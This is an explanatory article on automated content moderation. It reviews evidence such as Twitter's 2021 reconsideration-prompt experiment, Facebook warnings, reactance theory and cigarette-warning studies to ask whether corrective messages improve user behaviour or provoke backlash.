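# Do corrective messages from automated moderators change user behaviour or provoke backlash?

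## Corrective messages and the ways users can respond

Social networks, online games, comment sections and AI chatbots have rules about what people may write, and most of the large ones use software to enforce them. An automated moderator is software that detects possible rule-breaking and acts on it without a person deciding each case. The action often includes a corrective message, which tells the user that something they wrote, asked for or are about to post is wrong or against the rules. The message can be one line above the "post" button or a formal notice with a reason, a penalty and a link for appeals.

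The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires a service that removes or restricts a user's content to send that user a "statement of reasons", according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.8 billion such statements over 180 days in 2026, and software alone made 43% of the decisions. Unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds, so the total is higher than the number of times users were told they had said something wrong.

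Platforms hope that a corrective message will change how the recipient writes. The message may instead provoke backlash, meaning any response that makes matters worse: more rule-breaking, hostility, evasion, or the departure of users worth keeping.

### One comment from start to finish

Suppose a woman posts in favour of a new cycle lane, and a stranger types a reply: "You're a moron. Delete your account." When he presses the button to post it, the platform runs his text through a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to break a rule, usually from 0 to 1. Any score at or above a threshold the platform has already set, say 0.8, triggers a message or a penalty. The insult scores 0.93, so a message appears on his screen. He then has to respond in some way, even if he only closes the app.

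*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Twitter, now called X, ran a system of this kind. Twitter had trained the classifier on hand-labelled tweets. When a user pressed "Reply" on an English-language reply that reached the threshold, a prompt showed the draft again and asked whether the user wanted to review it. The user could then edit the reply, delete it or tweet it unchanged. Nobody else could see the draft in the meantime, and each user got the prompt on at most two tweets a day.

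One score can have several thresholds. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) examines a Facebook classifier for comments that threaten or incite violence. Facebook hides a comment from the default view if its score passes the first threshold, and deletes the comment and warns its author if the score passes a second, higher one. Some newer systems also chain classifiers together. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the gaming platform runs chat through small, fast models and sends the lines they cannot classify with confidence to much larger models, which handle context better.

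### The threshold and its two errors

Lowering the threshold at which an automated moderator flags remarks reduces false negatives (rule-breaking remarks it misses) but increases false positives (innocent remarks it flags).

Because most comments break no rule, wrongly flagged comments can account for most of the messages people receive. If 100 of 10,000 comments break the rules, a classifier with a low threshold might catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900. More than half of its messages, 99 of 179, would then go to people who had done nothing wrong. With a higher threshold, it might catch only 50 and wrongly flag 0.1% of the innocent comments. Only about 10 of its roughly 60 messages would then be mistaken, but half of the rule-breaking comments would get no message.

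A moderation system's precision is the share of flagged items that actually break the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) applies that definition to removals on Facebook and Instagram. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised its thresholds, switched off some of the automated systems that made the most mistakes and, in some cases, added layers of review. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same months, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. By the middle of 2026, worldwide precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so eight or nine of every hundred removals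 were mistakes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which is far smaller than the share of removals that were wrong. The share of removals is the useful figure for judging corrective messages, since only people who lost a post could get a notice about it. Twitter's prompt did better on this measure. Before the experiment, annotators read 1,929 replies that qualified for the prompt and judged 95% of them toxic.

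Flagging the cycle-lane insult may or may not be an error, depending on the rule. A classifier for insults should flag it, but a classifier for hate speech should not, because the comment attacks no protected group. This is a common error in hate speech classifiers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that an inspection of tweets scoring in the top 0.5% for hatefulness found that an average of 38% across languages were merely offensive. Most of the other false positives quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, or involved context or spelling.

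Posts that an automated moderator wrongly leaves unlabelled often score just below the threshold for a label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 image posts that the social network Bluesky had probably been wrong to leave unlabelled, and 22 of them had scored between 0.55 and the threshold. A threshold of 0.55 would have caught those 22, but also an unknown number of harmless pictures.

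Moving the threshold helps only as far as the classifier can tell the two groups apart. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested classifiers that judge when a facilitator should step into an online discussion. Raising the threshold made them miss many more of the right moments and barely improved their precision. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, by sending messages in closed channels. AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest setting. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod caught every one, so it seems to respond largely to particular words.

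Choosing a threshold therefore partly means choosing which mistake to tolerate. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses two thresholds, with human review for posts that score between them. The system may let through at most 5% of hateful posts and flag at most 10% of the others. Among the pairs of thresholds that meet both limits, the method picks the one that sends the fewest posts to human review.

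### The kinds of message

The messages differ mainly in when they arrive and who can see them. The table gives an invented example of each for the cycle-lane comment.

| Kind | When | Who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration prompt | Before posting | The writer | "Others may find this hurtful. Edit, cancel or post anyway?" |
| Removal notice | After the platform takes the comment down | The writer | "We removed your comment because it insults another user. You can appeal." |
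| Warning label | While the comment stays up | Readers, and often the writer | "This comment may break our rule on personal attacks." |
| Public reply | After posting | Everyone in the thread | A bot answers underneath: "Please criticise the idea and leave the person out of it." |
| Private conversation | After posting | The writer | A bot writes privately: "You sounded angry about the cycle lane. What bothers you about it?" |
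| Chatbot refusal | When the user asks for help | The user | Asked to make the insult crueller, a chatbot replies: "I won't write that, but I can help you argue against the lane." |

A refusal withholds something. If the chatbot added that decent people do not talk this way, its message would also include a rebuke, the part that passes moral judgement on the user. Any of the other kinds of message can include a rebuke too.

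Platforms combine these messages with each other and often with penalties. YouTube's *Post & interact with comments* help page describes reminders before posting, warnings after a removal, and "timeouts" that stop a user from commenting for up to 24 hours. When Facebook deletes a comment, it also warns the author, and it suspends repeat offenders for a day. A study of what users do next therefore measures the combined effect of these actions, not the effect of the warning's words alone.

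X's *Our range of enforcement options* describes labels that tell both a post's author and its readers that X has limited the post's reach. The author can appeal. The labels' original wording, as quoted in Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach*, began "Visibility limited" and then mentioned a possible breach of the rules against hateful conduct. Roblox also notifies everyone in a game chat when its software rewrites profanity, such as by changing "Hurry tf up!" to "Hurry up!" The original message still counts as a violation by the sender.

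Public warnings can also come from people outside the platform. In an experiment on Twitter, researchers tweeted warnings at people who had used hateful language and followed a recently suspended account. One version read, "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily". *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021) lists six versions and a seventh group that received no warning.

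### What users do next

The man commenting on the cycle lane might comply immediately by cutting "moron" and writing that the lane will slow down the buses. Later compliance is a separate outcome, since he could post the insult unchanged but avoid name-calling in another argument a week later, or delete this insult and insult somebody else tomorrow.

A user might also argue, by appealing or complaining to the moderators. This can be a nuisance for the platform, but it is not always backlash, because the user is sometimes right. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that made them and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose which decisions to contest, so 30% is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

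Users can evade the classifier by changing the form of a message but keeping its meaning, such as by writing "m0ron" for "moron". They could also become more offensive by adding a second insult, perhaps out of psychological reactance, the anger and defiance people feel when a freedom seems threatened. Katsaros and colleagues compared edited replies with the original drafts and found that some users had softened their words, some had disguised them with asterisks and a few had added a fresh attack. Users might also withdraw, by posting less or leaving altogether.

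Researchers do not always keep these responses apart. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events and estimated two probabilities for each user. One is for "self-censorship", based on a fall in posting steeper than 95% of users show. The other is for "resistance", based on an unusually high rate of further moderation. Compliance is what remains:

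P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

On this definition, somebody who switches to "m0ron" and never gets caught again counts as a complier.

A single message can also improve a user's behaviour while discouraging them from participating. If the man deletes his insult, the thread improves. But if he then feels scolded and stops visiting, the site loses his helpful answers about bus routes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a mild version of this on Facebook among people with no recent violation. In the week after a deletion and warning, these users had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than similar users just under the threshold, who averaged 0.23. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments overall, compared with the similar users' average of 13. That week's data alone could support a report of either better behaviour or chilled speech. Over four weeks, the drop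 in violations persisted, while the drop in commenting shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Users can also react in opposite ways that an average doesn't show. If a prompt leads ten users to calm down and two to become nastier, total abuse may fall even though the people those two target are worse off.

### Why experiments need a control group

Katsaros and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on 219,052 Twitter users. Each user joined the experiment on first writing a reply that crossed the threshold, and half were randomly assigned to see the prompt. The other half, the control group, did not see it. With groups this large, random assignment makes the two nearly alike, even in traits nobody measured, and both lived through the same six weeks of news. Any difference in behaviour larger than chance would plausibly produce is therefore likely due to the prompt.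 The prompted users sent about 6% fewer offensive replies than the control group.

Comparing the same users before and after a message is weaker evidence, because a message arrives at an unusual moment. The man at the cycle lane got his when he was angrier than usual, and he would probably have cooled down by the next day without it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute that change to the message. In the Twitter experiment, the control group never saw a prompt, and most of its users still wrote no second offensive reply during the six weeks. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, for instance when an election makes everyone ruder just after the messages go out. Platforms still seldom randomise removals, because a control group's harmful posts would have to stay online and malicious users could exploit the gap. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore compared users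 whose comments had scored just above Facebook's threshold with users whose comments had scored just below it.

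## Why a correction may work and why it may provoke resistance

An experiment can show that a message changed users' behaviour without showing why, and the reason affects how later messages should be written. Wording matters a great deal if a message works by teaching a rule, but hardly at all if it works by interrupting an angry person. Either kind of message could make some users behave worse if they resent instructions. Much of the theory about this resentment comes from research on health campaigns, where psychologists have long studied why some people defy good advice.

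### From a threatened freedom to defiance

The psychologist Jack Brehm published his theory of psychological reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sequence of four steps.

The sequence starts with a freedom, something a person knows about and feels able to do. The man in the cycle-lane argument may have called strangers morons for years without consequence, so he counts it as a freedom. The same message takes less away from a newcomer who never thought of insults as an option.

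The next step is a threat to that freedom, which can be anything that makes the behaviour harder, including an attempt at persuasion. Brehm distinguished threats from eliminations, which make the behaviour impossible. A reconsideration prompt with a "post anyway" button threatens the man's freedom to insult people, while a removal eliminates it, at least for that comment.

A threat to someone's freedom arouses reactance, the motivation to get that freedom back. Severe threats arouse more reactance than mild ones, and an obvious intent to persuade adds to it. People can also feel reactance when someone else loses a freedom, though their bodies respond later than when their own freedom is threatened. A public correction could therefore annoy bystanders too.

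Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. The direct way is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, making them too young to drink. Indirect ways include encouraging others to do the forbidden thing or attacking whoever forbade it. Online, the man might post his insult unchanged, cheer on somebody else's or abuse the moderators. If nothing works, he may stop feeling reactance and give up, much as people do in learned helplessness, so a user who goes quiet after a warning has not necessarily accepted it.

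Some people are more prone to reactance than others. In one study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory provoked more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only in people who already scored high on a personality measure of reactance. Critics question whether such scales measure a distinct trait or just a general tendency towards bad moods. Still, such differences would explain how the same prompt could calm most users and provoke a few.

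### Measuring anger and objections

Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly. Early researchers inferred it from its supposed results, such as boomerang effects. This made the theory hard to test, because the behaviour that reactance was supposed to explain was also the evidence for it.

Dillard and Shen, two communication researchers, offered a way out in 2005. They treated reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message, and ran parallel studies of messages that urged people to floss or to drink less alcohol. Their model runs in one direction:

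perceived threat to freedom → anger and negative thoughts → less favourable attitude and weaker intention

In both studies, the threat had no further link with people's attitudes or intentions once the researchers accounted for the combined score for anger and negative thoughts (full mediation).

*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomised trial with 4,013 participants, measured reactance with a typical questionnaire. Four statements measured the perceived threat to freedom, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." Another four asked whether the message made the participant feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and three asked whether the participant's thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score was the average of the seven answers about feelings and thoughts. Other researchers ask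 people to write down their thoughts and have coders rate them, which is slower but lets participants raise objections that the questionnaire's designers did not foresee.

*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that a meta-analysis of 20 studies supported Dillard and Shen's combined measure over competing versions. Rosenberg and colleagues identify the meta-analysis as Rains's from 2013 and note that it also supported the order of the steps, with the perceived threat coming first. This is good evidence of how people react to persuasive messages in the minutes after reading them, but weaker evidence of how they behave, because studies in this tradition mostly ask about attitudes and intentions.

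Images, as well as words, can provoke reactance. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, ran two experiments on environmental appeals, with 240 and 259 participants. People felt a greater threat to their freedom when the person in the picture looked angry or loomed over the viewer, or when the advert set a crossed-out picture of cars beside a ticked picture of a train. Each feature was associated with more reactance and less persuasion. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, so part of the response came from the audience rather than the design. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, found that a chatbot caused more reactance when it gave advice bluntly than when it gave advice politely.

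### Do people who resent a warning still act on it?

Research on cigarette warnings is useful here because it has measured resentment and behaviour in the same people.

*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California. For four weeks, staff put labels on the cigarette packs that smokers brought to weekly appointments. Half the smokers got a picture of a health harm, with text, on the top half of the front and back. The others got a text-only warning on the side, where American packs already carried one. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The smokers reported these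 outcomes themselves. The labels also differed in size, position and text, so the trial compares a forceful warning with a weak one and does not isolate the effect of the picture.

The forceful warning also provoked more resentment. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk*, analysed what the same smokers had felt on first seeing their labels. Three statements measured reactance: that the health effect was "overblown", that the warning was trying to manipulate the smoker, and that it was annoying. Other questions asked how scared, regretful, on edge, disgusted and sad the label made them feel. The pictures raised both scores, but the two scores had opposite links with the intention to quit four weeks later. Multiplying the standardised coefficients along each path gives its contribution:

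- Through fear, disgust and the other unpleasant emotions: 0.40 × 0.41 ≈ +0.16
- Through reactance: 0.25 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.04

On these figures, reactance offset about a quarter of the increase from unpleasant emotions. However, the calculation treats the smokers' reactions as causes, when only exposure to the pictures was randomised. A smoker with no wish to quit might find any warning annoying and keep smoking regardless.

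Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Reactance to Health Warnings Scale*, showed 1,413 adults online pictures of cigarette packs with warning labels and developed a 27-statement questionnaire covering nine kinds of reactance. Five kinds reduced how much smokers said the pictures made them want to quit. One of the five was a sense of personal attack, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "This warning tells me that I'm stupid". The labels only described health harms, but some readers evidently felt criticised anyway. Moderators should probably expect some users to react to corrections in the same way.

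Research on cigarette pack warnings often finds this mixture of resentment and benefit. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. According to a summary by Hall and colleagues (2016), pictorial warnings did better than text warnings on 20 of 25 outcomes, including the intention to quit, but also provoked more reactance, by 0.46 standard deviations.

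None of this shows what the resentful smokers did next. In *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016) surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months. Each extra point on a seven-point anger scale went with about 4% higher odds of trying to quit by the next survey, although the researchers had expected angrier smokers to make fewer attempts. The link was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for whether smokers avoided the warnings or skipped cigarettes because of them. Of the smokers who hid or avoided the warnings, 59% later tried to quit, compared with 36% of the rest.

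This was an observational study, and people who already worry about smoking may be both angrier at warnings and readier to quit. Cho and colleagues also measured only anger, whereas one of the three statements in Hall's analysis is about exaggeration. A smoker who thinks the danger is exaggerated has a reason to continue that a merely irritated smoker lacks, which may be why the two studies point in different directions. *Understanding the Role of Reactance to Pictorial Warnings on Cigarette Packs* (Hall, 2017) also reports that smokers with higher scores on the three statements tended to smoke more cigarettes per day, although heavy smokers may simply have more reason to object.

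*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test of graphic warnings, on 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. They were randomly assigned to three months of graphic packs, blank packs or their usual ones. The graphic packs made people think about quitting more often. But by the end, 5.5% of that group had gone 30 days without smoking, against 4.7% of the group with usual packs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Daily smoking fell by about two cigarettes in every group, and saliva tests also showed no difference between the groups. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found, and it showed no sign that graphic warnings made defiant smokers smoke more.

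Research on alcohol shows a similar gap between motivation and behaviour. The review *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* describes a laboratory experiment with 128 people in which more severe warnings increased avoidance and reactance, but also the motivation to drink less. Yet *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, a trial in an online shop, found no evidence that warnings, with or without images, changed how much alcohol people bought.

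So people who resent a warning sometimes act on it, and a platform should not treat angry replies as proof that its message failed. But the comparison with moderation has limits. Many smokers want to stop (42% of Cho and colleagues' sample planned to quit within six months), whereas few people plan to stop insulting others. Automated moderators also often warn people who have broken no rule, a problem that cigarette warnings don't have because they don't wrongly identify anyone as a smoker.

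### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Other researchers have studied whether correcting a false belief can strengthen it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In a 2005 experiment, 130 students read a mock news report about a speech by President George W. Bush on Iraq and weapons of mass destruction. Some versions included a correction, which cited an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the American invasion. About a third of conservatives who read the uncorrected version believed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who read the correction.

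That result came from only a few dozen conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a second experiment in 2006 with a changed question about the weapons, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole. But a correction about the effect of tax cuts on government revenue did backfire among them.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) describes five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, including the kind of partisan disputes where backfire should be most likely. No correction backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

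The two pairs of researchers later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which tested fact-checks of statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that apparent backfires occurred mostly on survey questions that people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next, which suggests that many of these backfires were measurement error. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfire effects are rare and cannot explain why political misperceptions last. He saw the fading benefits of corrections as a larger problem.

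These experiments measured beliefs, whereas a corrective message is meant to change behaviour. The man at the cycle lane could fully accept that "moron" breaks the rules and type it again to annoy the moderators. The failed replications therefore do not rule out a boomerang effect on behaviour, but they do remove the best-known reason to expect corrections to backfire routinely. They also suggest a different worry, that a message can persuade someone of its specific point without changing their general attitude.

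### Rival accounts of why messages work

The simplest explanation is that a message makes an angry user pause for a few seconds before posting and reconsider. If that is all it does, a delay with no message should work about as well as a carefully written message, and the benefit should mostly be limited to that one draft. A pause cannot explain the four-week fall in violations that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found on Facebook, because those users were warned after they had posted.

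A correction may instead work by supplying information. Some users do not know the rule or do not realise that it covers what they wrote. A clear explanation should help them the first time, but repeating it should add little. Messages can also work on people who already know the facts. Smokers in the online study by Hall and colleagues (2016) gave an average rating of 4.13 out of 5 to statements that the cigarette warnings told them nothing new. *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2018) reports that the pictures in the four-week trial changed almost no beliefs about the risks of smoking but still increased attempts to quit. The researchers concluded that the pictures worked by upsetting people and keeping the risk in their minds.

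People adjust to social norms, meaning what others around them do and approve of, so a message might also work by showing that most users dislike insults. In *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2006) tested signs against the theft of petrified wood in an Arizona national park. Visitors took about 8% of the marked pieces when the sign stressed how many past visitors had taken wood, but under 2% when it simply asked people not to. A prompt that complains about how much abuse the site receives could make abuse seem normal in the same way.

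Users may also fear penalties. Even a polite warning shows that software is checking what they write and that a suspension could follow. Fear can explain the Facebook result as well as information can, because Facebook suspends repeat offenders. But fear gives users a reason to avoid detection, which they can do by disguising an insult (writing "m0ron", for example) as well as by being polite. The effect should also shrink if users learn that nothing happens after the warning.

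The psychologist Tom Tyler put more weight on perceived fairness than on the risk of punishment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities followed fair procedures. The perceived risk of punishment predicted reported obedience much less well. For moderation, this suggests that users should cooperate with a consistent decision that comes with a reason and a chance to reply, even if they dislike the outcome. Tyler's evidence is a survey about police and courts, though, and people's dealings with a website are briefer and easier to abandon.

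In a study of Reddit, Zhou and colleagues found more compliance after removals by bots than by human moderators. They link compliance to Tyler's account of fairness, resistance to reactance, and self-censorship to a loss of autonomy. These links are plausible but hard to confirm from posting records. For example, a user may comply out of fear, or go quiet because an attempt at defiance failed.

Several of these processes can operate at once, so useful experiments vary one feature at a time. Comparing a prompt with a silent delay of the same length would separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the words. Telling some users about penalties and others only about the rule would help separate the effect of fear of punishment from that of information. The table lists the results expected under each account. It includes reactance because reactance can work against any of the other processes.

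| Account | Repetition | Wording | Sender | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Helps each time, until users click through by habit | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Little change after the heated moment |
| Information | The first clear message does most of the work | Should name the rule and the words that broke it | Anyone the user trusts to know the rules | Lasting improvement, but mainly on that rule |
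| Social norms | Helps while other users visibly agree | Should stress that most users disapprove, not that abuse is common | A respected member of the user's own group works best | Improvement in that community, perhaps not elsewhere |
| Fear of penalties | Helps if penalties follow, and fails if the threats prove empty | Should state the consequence | Anyone with the power to punish | Improvement while detection seems likely, with some evasion |
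| Perceived fairness | Consistent decisions build cooperation, and repeated mistakes destroy it | Should be respectful, give a reason and offer an appeal | An authority the user considers neutral and legitimate | Lasting improvement, even when nobody is checking |
| Reactance | Each further message adds to the threat | Commands and rebukes make it worse, and a real choice softens it | Worst from a sender who seems to have no right to interfere | More rule-breaking, hostility to the sender or withdrawal |

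## Prompts that ask users to reconsider before posting

A reconsideration prompt should provoke less reactance than a removal because it still lets the user post. It is also easier to test, since a control group can keep using the site unchanged.

Few platforms have published tests of these prompts. In 2022, Katsaros and colleagues listed Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok among the services with similar prompts, and noted that none had shared detailed results. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) found that most public evidence on such features still came from company blog posts and press interviews. The 2021 Twitter experiment is the main exception for prompts about abuse. Twitter funded it and employed all three authors at the time.

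### What users did with Twitter's prompt

The experiment ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021. Only replies to other people, not original tweets, could trigger the prompt.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Almost a third of the prompts therefore had some effect, but many of the revisions improved nothing. The three researchers each compared the same 100 edited replies with the original drafts and took the majority label:

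| What the edit did | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Removed profanity or another attack | 37% |
| Left the offensive part essentially unchanged | 23% |
| Disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 18% |
| Abbreviated a swear word | 9% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

Users edited 22% of prompted replies, and 37% of those edits removed something. Only these edits, about 8% of all prompted replies, made the reply milder. Adding the roughly 9% that were cancelled, about 17% of prompts ended in cancellation or milder wording. Outside annotators read another 1,113 edited replies without seeing the drafts and judged 34% of them inoffensive, close to the researchers' 37%.

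The added attacks are the clearest sign of backlash. If the 3% figure is right, about one prompt in 150 made a reply nastier, while one in six led to milder wording or no reply. The figure is based on only three cases in 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Even at 8%, milder or abandoned replies would outnumber nastier ones by more than nine to one.

Over the whole experiment, prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between about 4% and 9%. Prompted users sent 1.3% more replies in total than the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The prompts are unlikely to have reduced total replies by much more than 1%.

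The researchers had also expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would post fewer things they regretted. Deletions did not change, but this is weak evidence about whether the prompts spare people regret, because the experiment could hardly have detected the effect. Users deleted about 18 tweets each during the experiment, for many reasons, and the prompts prevented only 0.4 offensive replies per user. Even if users would otherwise have posted and later deleted every one of those replies, the difference in deletions would have been no larger than the standard error (0.41).

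A rough calculation suggests that about three-quarters of the 6.4% reduction came from the replies that triggered the prompts, assuming that users did not cancel an insult only to retype it. Prompted users saw about 1.9 prompts each. About 9% of those prompts led to a cancellation and another 7% to a reply that the annotators no longer found offensive, which would remove about 0.3 offensive replies per user, out of a total reduction of 0.4. This fits the account in which an angry user pauses and thinks again.

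The calculation also helps explain why the overall effect was modest. Users saw around one prompt for every three offensive replies they sent, presumably because of the limit of two prompts a day. Without the limit, the prompt might have stopped more offensive replies, or users might have tired of it sooner.

### Did the change last?

Katsaros and colleagues argue that the prompts also changed what users wrote later. As evidence, they cite the number of people in each group who wrote further replies that reached the threshold, whether sent or unsent. Dividing these counts by the number of people who wrote a first such reply gives the following shares.

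| Flagged replies written | Control group | Prompted group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 37.9% | 36.3% | 4.3% fewer |
| At least 3 | 20.1% | 18.4% | 8.3% fewer |
| At least 4 | 12.7% | 11.2% | 11.5% fewer |
| At least 5 | 8.6% | 7.5% | 12.9% fewer |

The paper's discussion states that 20% fewer prompted users than unprompted users wrote five or more flagged replies, but its counts give a figure of 12.9%. The absolute differences are small. For every 1,000 users, the prompt prevented about 16 from writing a second flagged reply and 11 from writing a fifth.

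The gap widened because a series of small reductions added up. Among users who had written one flagged reply, the prompted group was 4.3% less likely to write another. The difference was 4.1% among those who had written two, 3.5% after three and 1.6% after four. The later comparisons are less reliable than the first, because the users who reach a third or fourth flagged reply in one group may differ from those who do so in the other. But they give no reason to think that each further prompt worked better than the last.

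Twitter echoed the paper in describing the result as a "sustained change in user behavior". That is too strong, because users in the prompted group could see a prompt on any day of the experiment, so the figures do not show whether the improvement would last once the prompts stopped. Users also joined throughout the six weeks, and the researchers could follow the last ones for only a few days.

The reason for the later improvement is also uncertain. Users may have learned from the prompt that other people found their replies offensive, or they may only have wanted to avoid seeing it again. The experiment could have tested this by counting insults in original tweets, where the prompt never appeared. Users who had come to disapprove of insults should post fewer of them there too, while those who only wanted to avoid the prompt would have no reason to change.

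Some users may instead have learned to evade the classifier. More than a quarter of the hand-labelled edits disguised or abbreviated a swear word, and some users may have started their next reply with a disguise such as "m0ron" already in place. The researchers used the same classifier to trigger prompts and to count later offences, so any disguise it missed would look like better behaviour. They hand-checked a sample of edited replies but not the replies that users wrote later. Evasion could therefore account for some of the later improvement, but the experiment can't show how much.

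Another possibility is that prompted users had fewer quarrels to continue. A user who cancels an insult doesn't get one back, and so has nothing to answer. Of the replies to prompted users' flagged tweets, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. This difference fits the explanation, but two replies in a thousand is too small to explain much. Arguments that never started might account for a larger reduction in abuse, but this comparison leaves them out.

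Grüning and Katsaros's trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, bear on this explanation because they reduced the abuse people saw without correcting anybody. In the larger trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor hid posts and comments with high toxicity scores from the newsfeeds of 50,000 members and left the feeds of another 50,000 unchanged. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Over the next 60 days, the members with cleaner feeds visited as often and posted as much as the others, and wrote offensive content at about the same rate.

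So seeing less abuse does not seem to make people noticeably less abusive. However, offensive writing is rare on Nextdoor, which makes a change hard to detect. In an earlier trial with a weaker filter, there was about one reported comment per 80 members in a month, and the trial could reliably detect a change in that rate only if it was about half or larger. Also, everyone in the Twitter experiment had just written something offensive, whereas most Nextdoor members had not and so were less likely to be in a quarrel that could be ended.

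### Why repeated prompts lose force

Twitter users responded most to the first prompt they saw. They cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered it, and that share fell with each further prompt. They also revised their replies less often and posted them unchanged more often.

The weaker response to later prompts could have reflected who received them. Most users (63%) wrote only one flagged reply, so those who saw a fifth prompt were an unusually abrasive group who might have ignored the first one just as readily. Katsaros and colleagues checked by grouping users according to how many flagged replies they wrote during the experiment. The groups responded alike to the first prompt, with users who would write five or more flagged replies cancelling 11% of the time, the same rate as those who wrote only one. Within each group, users then became more likely to send their replies as the prompts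 continued, which shows that the same people were responding less.

This finding is encouraging because frequent offenders did respond to the prompt, at least at first. But the decline still has several possible explanations.

Habit is the most obvious reason a prompt would work less well the more often a user sees it. Once the screen is familiar, it no longer interrupts users, and they can click through it without reconsidering. Users who ignore the first prompt also learn that there is no penalty, which would weaken any effect that depended on fear of one. Katsaros and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that some users may have started reconsidering before they pressed "Reply", so the drafts that were still flagged were the ones they really meant to send.

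By their own numbers, this last process could be substantial. Suppose that the 4.3% missing from the second row of flagged replies would all have cancelled that reply if they had written it. The cancellation rate at the second prompt would then fall from 11% to about 7% even if nobody had grown tired of the screen. This assumption is extreme, and the figures cannot establish how close it is to the truth. Even so, a platform should not judge a prompt only by how many people obey it, because a prompt that taught everybody to think first would eventually have a very low rate of edits.

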